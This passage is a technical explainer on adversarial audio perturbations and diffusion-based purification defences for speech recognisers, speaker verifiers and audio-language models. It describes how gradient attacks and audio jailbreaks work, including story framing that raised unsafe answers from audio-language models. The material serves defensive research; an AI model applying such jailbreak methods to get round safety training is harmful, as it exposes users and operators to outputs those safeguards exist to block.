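# Purifying adversarial speech with diffusion models and vocoder resynthesis

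## Adversarial speech and the idea of purifying it

Adversarial speech contains a small, computed disturbance that makes a machine misinterpret it while a human listener notices little or nothing. The machine may be a speech recogniser, which transcribes the words; a speaker-verification system, which checks whether a recording comes from a claimed speaker; or an audio-language model, which takes audio directly and answers in text or speech.

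One defence is purification, in which a generative model trained to produce realistic speech rewrites every incoming recording before the protected system receives it. The aim is to remove the adversarial perturbation while preserving the speech. Much of the appeal is that the protected system does not have to change, so an operator can put a purifier in front of a model they cannot retrain.

### From a waveform to an answer

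A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 a second in speech systems, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Most systems first turn this list into a mel spectrogram. They cut the recording into short overlapping windows, compute the energy at each frequency in each window, and group the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. In the audio model of the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), each window lasts 25 milliseconds, a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, and there are 128 bands, so a second of sound becomes a table of 100 columns and 128 rows.

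A neural network called an encoder then converts the columns into features, which speech recognisers and speaker verification systems use differently. DeepSpeech, the recogniser attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), gives a probability for every character 50 times a second, and a decoder searches for the phrase that fits best. Speaker verification needs only one vector for the whole utterance, called the speaker embedding. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings of 256 or 512 numbers. The system compares the embedding of the test recording with that of an enrolment recording and accepts the speaker if the similarity score is above a threshold.

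*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an audio-language model into three parts: an encoder, a projector that maps the encoder's features into the language model's word-vector space, and the language model itself. The model in *FireRedAudio* (FireRed Team, Xiaohongshu, 2026) has 100 spectrogram columns per second of audio, 50 feature vectors per second after the encoder's first layers, and 12.5 after the adapter, which is its projector. Each final vector represents 80 milliseconds of sound, or 1,280 of the original audio samples. The language model reads these vectors along with the text instructions and writes its reply.

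Attackers can exploit the fact that the whole chain from audio sample to output is usually differentiable. *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the step from waveform to mel spectrogram is differentiable. Anyone with access to the network can therefore compute how a small change to each sample would affect the final output, and change all the samples at once to push the output where they want it. Luo and colleagues add that continuous features of this kind preserve more of the tone and manner of speech than discrete codes do, which also gives attackers more to exploit.

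### The perturbation and its size

If x is the list of samples in a recording, an adversarial perturbation is a second list δ of the same length, and the attacker submits x + δ. Carlini and Wagner studied targeted attacks on speech recognition, in which the attacker looks for the quietest δ that makes the recogniser output exactly the phrase the attacker chose. They took 100 clips, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and succeeded every time. An untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong output, has some use against a speaker classifier but very little against a speech recogniser, where it may cause only a misspelling.

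Without a limit on δ the attacker could simply replace the recording. Three measures are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2} \qquad \mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one sample, and the L2 norm measures the total change. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation, in decibels, so a higher SNR means a quieter attack.

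Wu and colleagues use an L∞ limit of 0.002 on a waveform scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so no sample may change by more than 0.2 per cent of full scale. If every sample changes by that much and the speech has an average (root-mean-square) level of 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 34 dB. For a quiet speaker at a level of 0.02, it is 20 dB. The same limit can therefore permit an attack that nobody notices on one recording but that adds a faint hiss to another.

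Their L2 limit of 0.253 is nearly equivalent to the L∞ limit of 0.002 for a one-second clip, since a perturbation with all 16,000 samples at the L∞ limit has an L2 norm of 0.002 × √16,000 ≈ 0.253. Under the L2 limit, however, the attacker can concentrate most of the perturbation in a short burst. The same L2 limit is also much stricter for a ten-second clip than for a one-second clip, because the norm is calculated over the whole clip.

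Some researchers state perturbation limits on the 16-bit scale, where samples run to about ±32,768. Dividing by 32,768 converts these limits to a scale of ±1. *WaveGuard* (2021) gives limits of 100 (about 0.003) for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 400 (about 0.012) for two later attacks and 500 (about 0.015) for the starting point of its own tests, a level it calls fairly perceptible. So 0.002 is a rather small perturbation to test a defence against. Carlini and Wagner report the perturbation's loudness by comparing its peak with the speech's. Their mean was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's.

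### Signal-level and semantic jailbreaks

An attack on an audio-language model usually aims to get an answer that the model's safety training should have prevented. A signal-level jailbreak does this with computed sound, either a perturbation spread over the speech or a noise segment added before or after it. An added segment need not be quiet, so the limits above may not apply to it. A semantic jailbreak uses the words spoken, for instance by persuading the model or framing the request as role play.

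A purifier might stop signal-level attacks, but not semantic ones, because those rely on the words, which a purifier is meant to preserve. This leaves a substantial gap. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that wrapping a spoken request in a story, without perturbing the audio, raised the share of unsafe answers from 7 to 38 per cent across ten open models.

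The two terms do not divide attacks cleanly. Feng and colleagues also recognise an acoustic layer, where the attacker varies accent, emotion or speaking rate without changing the request. Such a recording contains no δ to remove, and a purifier built to preserve the voice would presumably preserve the attack too.

### Two aims that conflict

A purifier has to remove δ while keeping whatever the protected system needs. But δ occupies the same samples and frequency bands as the speech, and the purifier has no label showing which recordings contain it. If it removes small variations indiscriminately, it also removes those that belong to the speech, such as a quiet consonant or the fine detail of a particular voice. How much loss is tolerable depends on the task. A classifier of ten spoken digits can still work after losing much of this detail. A speaker verifier needs the characteristics of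 the voice, a speech recogniser needs every word, and an audio-language model may need both as well as the background sounds.

The alternatives to purification have different trade-offs. Adversarial training retrains the protected model on attacked examples, which takes considerable computation and often protects poorly against attacks unlike those in the training set. Detection is meant to identify and reject attacked recordings, so a false alarm turns away a genuine user. Fixed filters, such as smoothing or cutting off high frequencies, alter every recording as a purifier does, but without a model of what speech is like.

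### What the attacker knows

In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) classify attackers in the usual way, by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients back to the waveform. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and either computes δ on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers, or queries the real model many times and uses the outputs to work out how to adjust δ. A grey-box attacker knows some parts of the model but not others.

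Attacks can also be adaptive, taking the purifier into account, or non-adaptive, ignoring it. Joshi and colleagues left non-adaptive attacks out of their study because such attacks make defences look better than they are. The term "white-box" may describe different attackers in different papers. In Joshi and colleagues' white-box adaptive attacks, the attacker may have access to the defence as well as the model. In the main comparison by Bai and colleagues, "white-box" means full access to the speaker-verification system alone, and they report attackers who also have access to the purifier separately, as "defender-aware".

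A robustness figure therefore applies only to the attack used to measure it, and the choice of defence depends on which attacks are expected. In speech-command tests by Wu and colleagues, under an adaptive white-box attack of 100 steps with the 0.002 limit, five fixed filters left 1 per cent of spoken digits correctly classified, the same as no defence. Adversarial training left 71 per cent, and their diffusion purifier, AudioPure, left 84 per cent. Under FAKEBOB, a query-based black-box attack, adversarial training did better than AudioPure, with 92 per cent against 86.

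How the audio reaches the recogniser also matters. Carlini and Wagner assumed that the file goes straight in, without passing through a loudspeaker, room or microphone.

### How to read the error rates

Word error rate is the number of words a transcript wrongly inserts, drops or replaces, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, which needs to be stated. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only when the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. By that standard, a purifier that turns every attacked recording into gibberish reduces the attack success rate to zero, and of the two measures only word error rate shows that the speech was lost.

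A jailbreak aims to produce an unsafe answer, and Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were unsafe. They also report the benign refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, because a system that refuses every request is safe but useless.

Speaker verification has two kinds of error, accepting an impostor and rejecting the true speaker, and moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally frequent. On clean recordings, Bai and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 1.25 per cent for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verifier. After 200 steps of white-box attack, the rate rose to about 81 per cent, with the average signal-to-noise ratio still above 30 dB. Random scores would give 50 per cent, so a rate of 81 per cent means that impostors tend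 to score higher than the people they imitate.

The equal error rate is calculated at a new threshold for each set of scores, but a deployed system has to use a fixed one. Attack success rate at a fixed threshold is therefore the better measure of whether an impostor gets in. By that measure, FAKEBOB succeeded in 76.6 per cent of attempts on the same unprotected verifier.

### From images to speech

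Diffusion-based purification comes from image classification. Researchers had already tried other generative models as purifiers, such as generative adversarial networks and energy-based models, with disappointing results against adaptive attackers. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a type of model that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure adds a limited amount of Gaussian noise to the suspect image (forward noising), then removes it with the diffusion model (reverse denoising). The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the denoiser, trained only on natural images, is meant to restore the image without it. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time.

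Nie and colleagues gave the conflict between the two aims a mathematical form. Let t* be how far the forward noising runs. Their first theorem is that the distributions of clean and of attacked images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, never move apart as noise is added, so a larger t* makes the two harder to tell from each other. The second bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability, and if the denoiser's output stays bounded,

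$$\|\hat{x}-x\|\;\le\;\|\delta\|+C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}+C_2\,\gamma(t^*)$$

where γ(t*) starts at zero and grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and δ survives whole. So the first theorem argues for more noise and the second for less, and neither names the right amount.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moved images farther from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average L2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. They attribute the classifier's protection partly to the purifier's randomness, which disrupts the attacker's gradients, and partly to compression, which reduces the effect of a small perturbation. With the random draws held fixed, purification shrank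 a cloud of neighbouring images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a compatible view, that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely undo it. Both findings concern images and may not hold for speech.

DiffPure's reported robustness has fallen under better testing. The original figure on CIFAR-10 was 70.64 per cent of attacked images classified correctly. Liu and Wei list later estimates of 46.84 and 45.83 per cent under stronger attacks, and 16.8 per cent in a test that also removed the effect of the randomness. The 45.83 per cent figure comes from *ADBM* (2024), in which Li, Sun and colleagues judged the earlier adaptive attacks weak. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), a related purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59 to 24.06 per cent when the attacker used full gradients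 instead of an approximation. DiffPure is nevertheless still the standard diffusion defence for images, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026).

In 2021, before DiffPure, Joshi and colleagues protected speaker recognition by passing recordings through a vocoder, a model that generates a waveform from a mel spectrogram. Combined with added noise, the vocoder kept average accuracy under attack at 93 per cent, against 52 per cent without a defence. AudioPure, which shares two authors with DiffPure, brought diffusion purification to speech in 2023, and it was applied to speaker verification in 2024. Purification is less developed for audio-language models. In the survey by Feng and colleagues, the purification defences for these models add Gaussian noise but use no generative model to remove it.

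## How a diffusion model purifies a waveform

AudioPure, the purifier that Wu and colleagues published in 2023, applies DiffPure's forward noising and reverse denoising to the waveform. It uses a diffusion model that other researchers had trained to generate spoken digits and whose weights they had released. DiffPure was designed for images, and applying it to audio without changes caused two problems. Both matter most in the first few steps of the diffusion schedule, which are the only steps AudioPure uses.

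### Mixing in the noise

A diffusion model has a schedule of N steps. Each step n has a small number βₙ, the variance of the noise that the step adds, and turns the recording xₙ₋₁ into

$$x_n=\sqrt{1-\beta_n}\;x_{n-1}+\sqrt{\beta_n}\;z$$

Here z is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one per sample. The factor in front of xₙ₋₁ slightly reduces the recording's amplitude so that its energy does not grow without limit.

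A sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, so a purifier does not have to take these steps one at a time. Let αₙ = 1 − βₙ, and let ᾱₙ be the product of α₁ to αₙ. Then a single draw of z gives the result of all n steps:

$$x_n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;z$$

In a purifier, x is the recording as it arrives, with any perturbation still in it, and n is the purification step n*.

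The size of the noise depends on the schedule. Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020), in *DiffWave*, describe the digit model that AudioPure uses: it has 200 steps, with β rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. That makes βₙ simply n × 0.0001. At n* = 3, AudioPure's default,

$$\bar\alpha_3=0.9999\times0.9998\times0.9997\approx0.9994,\qquad \sqrt{\bar\alpha_3}\approx0.9997,\qquad \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_3}\approx0.0245$$

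The speech keeps almost its full level, and each sample gets a random error with a standard deviation of 0.0245. This is about 12 times the 0.002 limit that Wu and colleagues set on the attacker's perturbation, or about 150 times in energy.

The noise is also large relative to the speech. At an average speech level of 0.1, it is only 12 dB quieter than the voice, which is a clearly audible hiss, and for a quiet speaker at 0.02 it is louder than the voice. The same n* therefore degrades a quiet recording much more, so it is a good idea to first scale recordings to the level of the diffusion model's training data.

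The same n* can add different amounts of noise in different models. Kong and colleagues also trained models with 50 steps and β rising to 0.05, and on that schedule three steps give noise with a standard deviation of 0.058, more than twice as much. Reproducing a paper's purification step therefore requires its noise schedule as well as its n*.

### The network that estimates the noise

Kong and colleagues trained the digit model on SC09, the spoken digits from the Speech Commands dataset. It has 31,158 training recordings of one second each, about 8.7 hours from 2,032 speakers. In each round of training they took a clean recording, a random step n and fresh noise z, and mixed them by the formula above. The network, written ε_θ, where θ stands for its weights, receives the mixture and the step number and returns an estimate of z. Training makes the squared error of that estimate as small as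 possible:

$$\left\|\,z-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z,\;n\right)\right\|_2^2$$

The network has 36 convolution layers. Going by their sizes, each output sample depends on about three-quarters of a second of sound on either side, so the network can use most of a one-second word as context. This version is unconditional, meaning it receives no transcript or label, since neither is available during purification.

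This training involves no attacks. The network may still work as a purifier because, in every training example, the mixture differs from clean speech only by noise. An attacked recording with noise added differs from clean speech by that noise plus the perturbation δ. If δ does not resemble speech, the network may include it in its noise estimate.

A small trial by Kong and colleagues gives this some support. They added six kinds of background noise, including a running tap and an exercise bike, to test recordings and fed the results into the reverse process at step 25. The only noise used in training the network was white noise, yet they judged that it could readily remove the others. They published sound samples of the output but no error rates. Such noise is also easier to remove than an adversarial perturbation, because an attacker can adjust δ until the network preserves it as speech.

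### Running the process backwards

To generate a new digit, Kong and colleagues start from pure noise at step 200 and work down to step 0. AudioPure starts from the noised recording at step n*, so its reverse process is truncated. Each reverse step computes

$$x_{n-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_n}}\left(x_n-\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\right)+\sqrt{\tilde\beta_n}\;z',\qquad \tilde\beta_n=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{n-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\beta_n$$

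where z′ is a new draw of Gaussian noise. The bracket subtracts part of the estimated noise, and the last term puts a smaller amount of fresh noise back. On the 200-step schedule, the three steps from n* = 3 work out as follows.

| Step n | βₙ | Standard deviation of the noise in xₙ | Share of the estimated noise subtracted | Standard deviation of the fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0245 | one half | 0.0122 |
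| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0173 | two thirds | 0.0082 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | all | 0.0100 |

At the last step, n = 1, the general formula for β̃ₙ gives zero, but Kong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both set β̃₁ = β₁. Taken literally, this setting leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the finished recording. Many diffusion samplers add no noise at this step, and a builder should check whether theirs does.

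The complete procedure, then, is:

1. Choose n* and look up ᾱₙ at that step.
2. Multiply the incoming waveform by √ᾱₙ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(1 − ᾱₙ).
3. Apply the reverse update n* times, for n = n*, n* − 1 and so on down to 1.
4. Compute the mel spectrogram of the resulting waveform.
5. Give the spectrogram to the unchanged classifier.

If the classifier reads waveforms directly, step 4 is unnecessary. Steps 2 and 3 use random numbers, so the output for the same recording differs slightly each time.

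### Two corrections for audio

Nie and colleagues formulated DiffPure in continuous time, with t running from 0 to 1. A stochastic differential equation describes how noise is added, and they remove it by solving the reverse equation numerically. Wu and colleagues used the same formulation, setting t = n/N. But when they converted DiffWave to it directly, the output still contained much noise and the classifier made more mistakes, though they do not report how many more. They traced these problems to the variance of the reverse noise and to the schedule.

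DiffPure's reverse process adds fresh noise with variance β, while DiffWave's uses the smaller β̃. Earlier work on images found that the choice made little difference, but Wu and colleagues found that switching from β̃ to β in DiffWave made the output noisy.

The table shows a likely reason. Suppose the network estimates the noise at step 3 perfectly. Subtracting half of that noise leaves a variance of 0.00015. Adding β̃₃, another 0.00015, brings the total to 0.0003, which is exactly the noise level of step 2 in training. Adding β₃ instead brings it to 0.00045, 50 per cent more, so the network receives a recording noisier than any it was trained on at step 2. By step 100, β̃ and β differ by less than 2 per cent. Nie and colleagues illustrate their method on images at t* = 0.3, well into the schedule, whereas AudioPure's three steps out of 200 correspond to t* = 0.015.

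The schedule causes a similar error. Nie and colleagues increase β(t) linearly and compute ᾱ(t) from an integral. Wu and colleagues point out that this approximates the discrete values poorly when N is only 200, with the largest error near t = 0. With the usual scaling, the integral gives a noise variance of 0.00075 at step 3, which is 25 per cent higher than the 0.0006 used to train the network. At step 100, the two variances differ by well under 1 per cent.

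They fixed this by using β̃ for the reverse noise and taking β and ᾱ directly from DiffWave's discrete table. The solver's steps then amount to the reverse update given above, so anyone who only wants to purify recordings can run that update without the differential equation. The continuous form is useful mainly for computing gradients through the purifier.

*WaveGrad* (2020), which describes a diffusion model for 24 kHz audio, points to the same sensitivity. It states that the choice of noise schedule is critical to good sound, and that excess noise can leave a model unable to recover the waveform's low-amplitude detail.

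### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues justify the noising with the same theorem as Nie and colleagues. Let p be the distribution of clean recordings and q that of attacked ones, and let pₜ and qₜ be what they become after noising up to time t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero when they are identical, and grows as it gets easier to tell from a recording which of the two it came from. If both densities are smooth and fall off quickly, then

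$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\;\le\;0$$

D_F is the Fisher divergence, an average squared difference between the gradients of the two log-densities. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the divergence on the left cannot increase.

*LoRID* (2024), a paper on purifying images, proves the result for discrete steps, which real purifiers use. The proof splits the divergence at step n into the divergence at step n + 1 and a remainder that cannot be negative. So the divergence between the two distributions never increases from one step to the next.

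The theorem shows that noising brings the distributions of clean and attacked recordings closer together, but not how close they are after three steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the perturbation is removed. It also applies to any two distributions, including recordings of "five" and recordings of "nine", so enough noise eventually destroys the word as well.

If a one-second clip and its attacked version differ by the full 0.002 in every sample, the total distance between them is 0.253. Three noising steps turn each into a distribution of possible recordings with a standard deviation of 0.0245 in every direction. The centres of the two distributions are still about 0.253 apart, or ten standard deviations. Anyone who knew δ could therefore tell the two apart almost without error, by multiplying each of the 16,000 samples by the sign of δ at that point and adding the results, so that the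 random noise largely cancels.

The noise is twelve times larger than the perturbation on any one sample, but it is far too weak to hide the perturbation as a whole. Bringing the centres within one standard deviation of each other would take about 35 steps, and AudioPure's accuracy has already fallen a long way by step 10. The two populations may well be closer together than this one pair, since an observer would not know δ, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much closer. The noise has not erased δ after three steps, so the denoiser and the randomness are more likely to be what protects the classifier.

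The previous section's bound on a single purified input, from Nie and colleagues, is too loose to help much here. Its constant C₁ grows with the number of samples and is about 181 for 16,000 samples and 95 per cent probability. At three steps, the first two terms add up to 0.253 + 4.44, or roughly 4.7, before the third is added. The attacked recording was only 0.253 from the clean one, so the bound allows the purified recording to be more than eighteen times as far away.

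Some evidence also suggests that closeness of distributions is the wrong thing to measure. Liu and Wei compared sets of purified and clean images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's features. Purification reduced the distance between attacked and clean images, but across several purification methods and numbers of steps, a smaller distance did not consistently correspond to better robustness.

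### The speech-command experiment

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on the ten SC09 digits. Their main classifier was a ResNeXt, a convolutional network designed for images, which takes the mel spectrogram as input. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes all the waveform's samples in the direction that increases the classifier's error and brings the perturbation back within the limit after each change. The attacker knew the whole defence and computed gradients through the purifier.

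The table gives the percentage of digits that each system classified correctly. The L∞ limit was 0.002 and the L2 limit 0.253.

| Defence | No attack | L∞, 10 attack steps | L∞, 100 attack steps | L2, 100 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Five fixed filters | 99–100 | 2–6 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 |
| AudioPure on the waveform | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 |
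| AudioPure on the spectrogram | 99 | 92 | 71 | 49 |

AudioPure beats adversarial training by only three points against the 10-step L∞ attack, which Wu and colleagues used to train the adversarial baseline. The lead grows to 13 points when the attack runs for 100 steps, and to 19 when the L2 norm replaces L∞. This fits the usual argument for purifiers, that they don't need to be trained on an attack to defend against it. But AudioPure lowers accuracy on clean recordings by three points, which adversarial training did not do. For a system that is rarely attacked, that loss could easily matter more than the added robustness.

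Wu and colleagues also tested a black-box attack, in which they trained a substitute classifier on the defended system's outputs and computed perturbations on the substitute. With one purification step, the defended system classified 99 per cent of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 22 per cent for the undefended classifier.

The purifier also protected classifiers other than the ResNeXt. With four spectrogram classifiers, accuracy after 70 attack steps was between 79 and 85 per cent. With M5, a network that reads the waveform directly, it was 70 per cent. M5 was a weaker classifier even before the attack, with 94 per cent accuracy on clean digits with or without purification.

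These 2023 results come from one-second recordings of single words, with ten possible answers. Wu and colleagues write that the method is applicable to speech recognition, but they did not test it on that task. *DiffPure*'s figures for images fell considerably when later researchers used stronger attacks, so it is safer to treat 84 per cent as an upper estimate.

AudioPure scored lower on the only other dataset tested. This dataset has four keywords in recordings of 0.48 to 1.92 seconds, and DiffWave was first trained on its recordings for another 50,000 steps. AudioPure raised accuracy under a 10-step attack from 0 to 61 per cent, with 91 per cent on clean recordings. The test set had only 100 recordings, so the 61 per cent figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The experiment shows that the waveform model can handle recordings of different lengths, and it suggests that a purifier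 needs further training for new material.

A purifier may be harder to transfer to another task than to other words. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives the example of detecting synthetic voices. Purifiers for speech recognition are designed to recover intelligible speech, not to preserve the subtle traces of synthesis that a deepfake detector relies on.

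### Waveform or spectrogram

A mel spectrogram looks like an image, so one can run an image diffusion model on it. Wu and colleagues also built this version, called DiffSpec. They trained an image model on spectrograms of the SC09 digits, with 200 steps and the same range of β as DiffWave, and placed it between the feature computation and the classifier.

DiffSpec did slightly better than the waveform purifier on clean digits and under the 10-step L∞ attack, but testing only those conditions would have hidden its weakness against longer L∞ attacks and L2 attacks. After 100 L∞ steps, its accuracy fell to 71 per cent, compared with 84 for the waveform purifier. Under the L2 attack, DiffSpec scored 74 per cent against the waveform purifier's 89 after ten steps, and 49 against 84 after 100.

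Wu and colleagues suggest the cause is that a spectrogram holds much less information than the waveform, which leaves the purifier less to work with. That may be right, although DiffSpec did slightly better on clean digits, where having less information should also hurt. Another possible cause is the logarithmic scale that spectrograms usually use. Where the speech is ten times weaker than the perturbation, the perturbation raises the level by 20 dB, which is a large change for a purifier that adds only a little noise. An L2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation in such places.

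The comparison is also between two particular models that differ in more than the representation. DiffWave was trained for a million steps and DiffSpec for 80,000, and they use different kinds of network. An image model like DiffSpec needs inputs of fixed width, so longer recordings would have to be split into segments.

*DualPure* (2024) later combined the two approaches by first disrupting the perturbation in the waveform and then running a diffusion model on the frequency features. On speech commands, it reports gains of about 6.3 per cent under white-box attack and 1.08 per cent under black-box attack. So a spectrogram purifier may be workable if an earlier step weakens the perturbation before it reaches the features.

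### Other denoisers

The goal is to restore clean speech, so methods other than diffusion models might also work. Wu and colleagues tried two on the same digits.

DefenseGAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a random vector into a recording. It searches for the vector whose recording is closest to the input, then gives that recording to the classifier in place of the original. With WaveGAN as the generator, the classifier got 8 per cent of clean digits right, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and none under attack. Because the defence already failed on clean speech, this result is weak evidence about its robustness. WaveGAN probably could not reproduce the recordings well enough, and a better generator might improve the results.

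Conv-TasNet, a network designed to separate overlapping voices, is a stronger baseline. Wu and colleagues trained it to restore clean digits from adversarial versions they had computed in advance against the classifier. It kept accuracy on clean recordings at 98 per cent, higher than AudioPure did. But it had learned to remove only one collection of perturbations, and an attacker who computed gradients through it found others that reduced accuracy to 13 per cent after 10 attack steps and 1 per cent after 70.

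They then trained Conv-TasNet further on fresh attacks against the denoiser and classifier together, leaving the classifier fixed. Accuracy after 70 attack steps rose to 41 per cent, but clean accuracy dropped to 90 per cent. AudioPure kept 84 per cent in the same test. The extra training lasted only 1,000 steps of 20 recordings each, so 41 per cent may not be this approach's limit.

When Wu and colleagues trained DiffWave further on recordings they had perturbed to distort the spectrogram, accuracy was unchanged against 10-step attacks and slightly lower, at 82 per cent, against 70-step attacks.

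## Purifying continuous speech and keeping the speaker's identity

Losses that are small for a single word add up over a sentence. After purification with AudioPure, 84 per cent of attacked digits and 97 per cent of clean digits were recognised correctly. If the same rates applied to each word in a ten-word sentence, and errors were independent, only about 17 per cent of attacked sentences and 74 per cent of clean ones would be free of errors. These are rough estimates, because a recogniser can use context to correct some mistakes.

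### What changes with a sentence

Sentences vary in length, so a purifier that runs an image diffusion model on spectrograms has to process a longer recording in square windows of a fixed size. The model denoises each window independently, with fresh random noise. If a word crosses a boundary, the model rebuilds it in two parts that may not fit together.

Sentences also contain pauses. An L∞ limit allows the attacker as large a perturbation in a pause, where no speech overlaps it, as in a loud vowel. The purifier should restore near-silence there, but a strong purifier can generate new sound. In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) added 400 steps of noise to a speech spectrogram and denoised it, and the result contained high-frequency energy that the original lacked.

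The same tendency could change words. Where noise has hidden part of the speech, a diffusion model fills the gap with something probable. An unusual name might become a common one, or a quiet "not" might disappear, and the sentence would still sound natural. Word error rate counts each of these changes as one error, the same as a garbled word, although a listener can more easily notice a garbled word. The risk should grow with purification strength, because the model has more to fill in. A builder can check for this by purifying clean speech and reviewing the words that changed, especially names, numbers and negations.

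### WavePurifier: different strengths for different frequencies

Guo and colleagues built WavePurifier for spoken commands. It tries to recover what the user said from the attacked audio. A defence that only detects attacks, such as WaveGuard, rejects the attacked command, so an attacker can still block a user's commands.

It purifies low, middle and high frequencies by different amounts, for two reasons. Speech recognisers depend mostly on the low-frequency formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. And an attacker computes the perturbation on the waveform, so its energy falls unevenly across the spectrum. The procedure is as follows:

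1. Compute a spectrogram with 256 frequency rows, and store the phase (the timing of each frequency's oscillation) separately.
2. Cut the spectrogram along the time axis into squares of 256 by 256. Pad a short recording with zeros, and let the last square of a long one reach back into the frames before it.
3. Noise and denoise each square three times from the start, using a different purification step each time.
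4. Assemble one square from the three results, taking the band below 2 kHz from the first, 2–4 kHz from the second and 4–8 kHz from the third.
5. Join the squares, put the stored phase back and convert the result to a waveform.
6. Run an ordinary noise-reduction algorithm to remove what the diffusion model left behind.
7. Pass the waveform to the unchanged recogniser.

Step 5 uses the phase of the attacked recording. Where the perturbation is stronger than the speech, as in a pause, that phase comes mostly from the perturbation, so part of the perturbation bypasses the diffusion model.

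Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a released image diffusion model on spectrograms of clean speech. They compared square spectrograms with sides of 64, 128 and 256 points, and errors fell steadily as the squares grew. They attribute this to the wider context. But the larger squares also had finer frequency resolution, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from context. The deepfake purifier described below also uses 256-point squares, each covering about two seconds.

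#### Choosing the three steps

Guo and colleagues measured results mainly by character error rate (CER), which is word error rate computed on letters. They looked for the steps that minimise

$$y=\mathrm{CER}(\text{purified},\ \text{user's words})-0.1\times\mathrm{CER}(\text{noised},\ \text{attacker's phrase})$$

The first term rewards recovering the command, and the second, which has a small weight, rewards moving away from the attacker's phrase. With the same step for the whole spectrogram, the error fell until about step 40, stayed level until step 60, then rose. Step 40 gave the lowest y for all three attacks they tried. They then fixed the top band at 40 and tried values from 40 to 60 for the other two bands, which meant purifying each recording 400 times.

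Two of the attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and SpecPatch, targeted the DeepSpeech recogniser, and the third, Qin-I, targeted Google's Lingvo. Qin-I uses a model of hearing to make the perturbation less noticeable. SpecPatch adds a patch to the spectrogram that still works when the surrounding sentence changes. Each attack used 100 pairs of a five-second sentence and a target command.

| Attack | Attack success rate without a defence | Best steps (low, middle, high band) | CER at those steps | CER with shared steps and noise reduction |
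|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 60, 56, 40 | 21% | about 10% |
| Qin-I | 96% | 56, 40, 40 | 5% | about 5% |
| SpecPatch | 87% | 57, 41, 40 | 19% | about 20% |

The last column uses steps of 56, 40 and 40 for every attack, since a defender does not know which attack to expect. The middle and high bands use the same step, so two diffusion runs would be enough instead of three. Adding noise reduction roughly halved the error for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the diffusion model seems to leave a good deal of removable noise behind.

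Guo and colleagues conclude that low frequencies need strong purification and high frequencies only a little. Their search supports the claim about low frequencies better than the one about high frequencies. They never tried more than 40 steps in the top band while varying the other two bands, so they could not have found that the top band also benefits from more steps.

They also argue mathematically that exactly one best step exists. They add the distance that remains between clean and attacked speech after noising to Nie and colleagues' bound on the purified output, and look for the minimum of the sum. Let x be the accumulated noise, ∫β, let p be the size of the perturbation, and let C and C_s be constants. The sum can have a minimum only where

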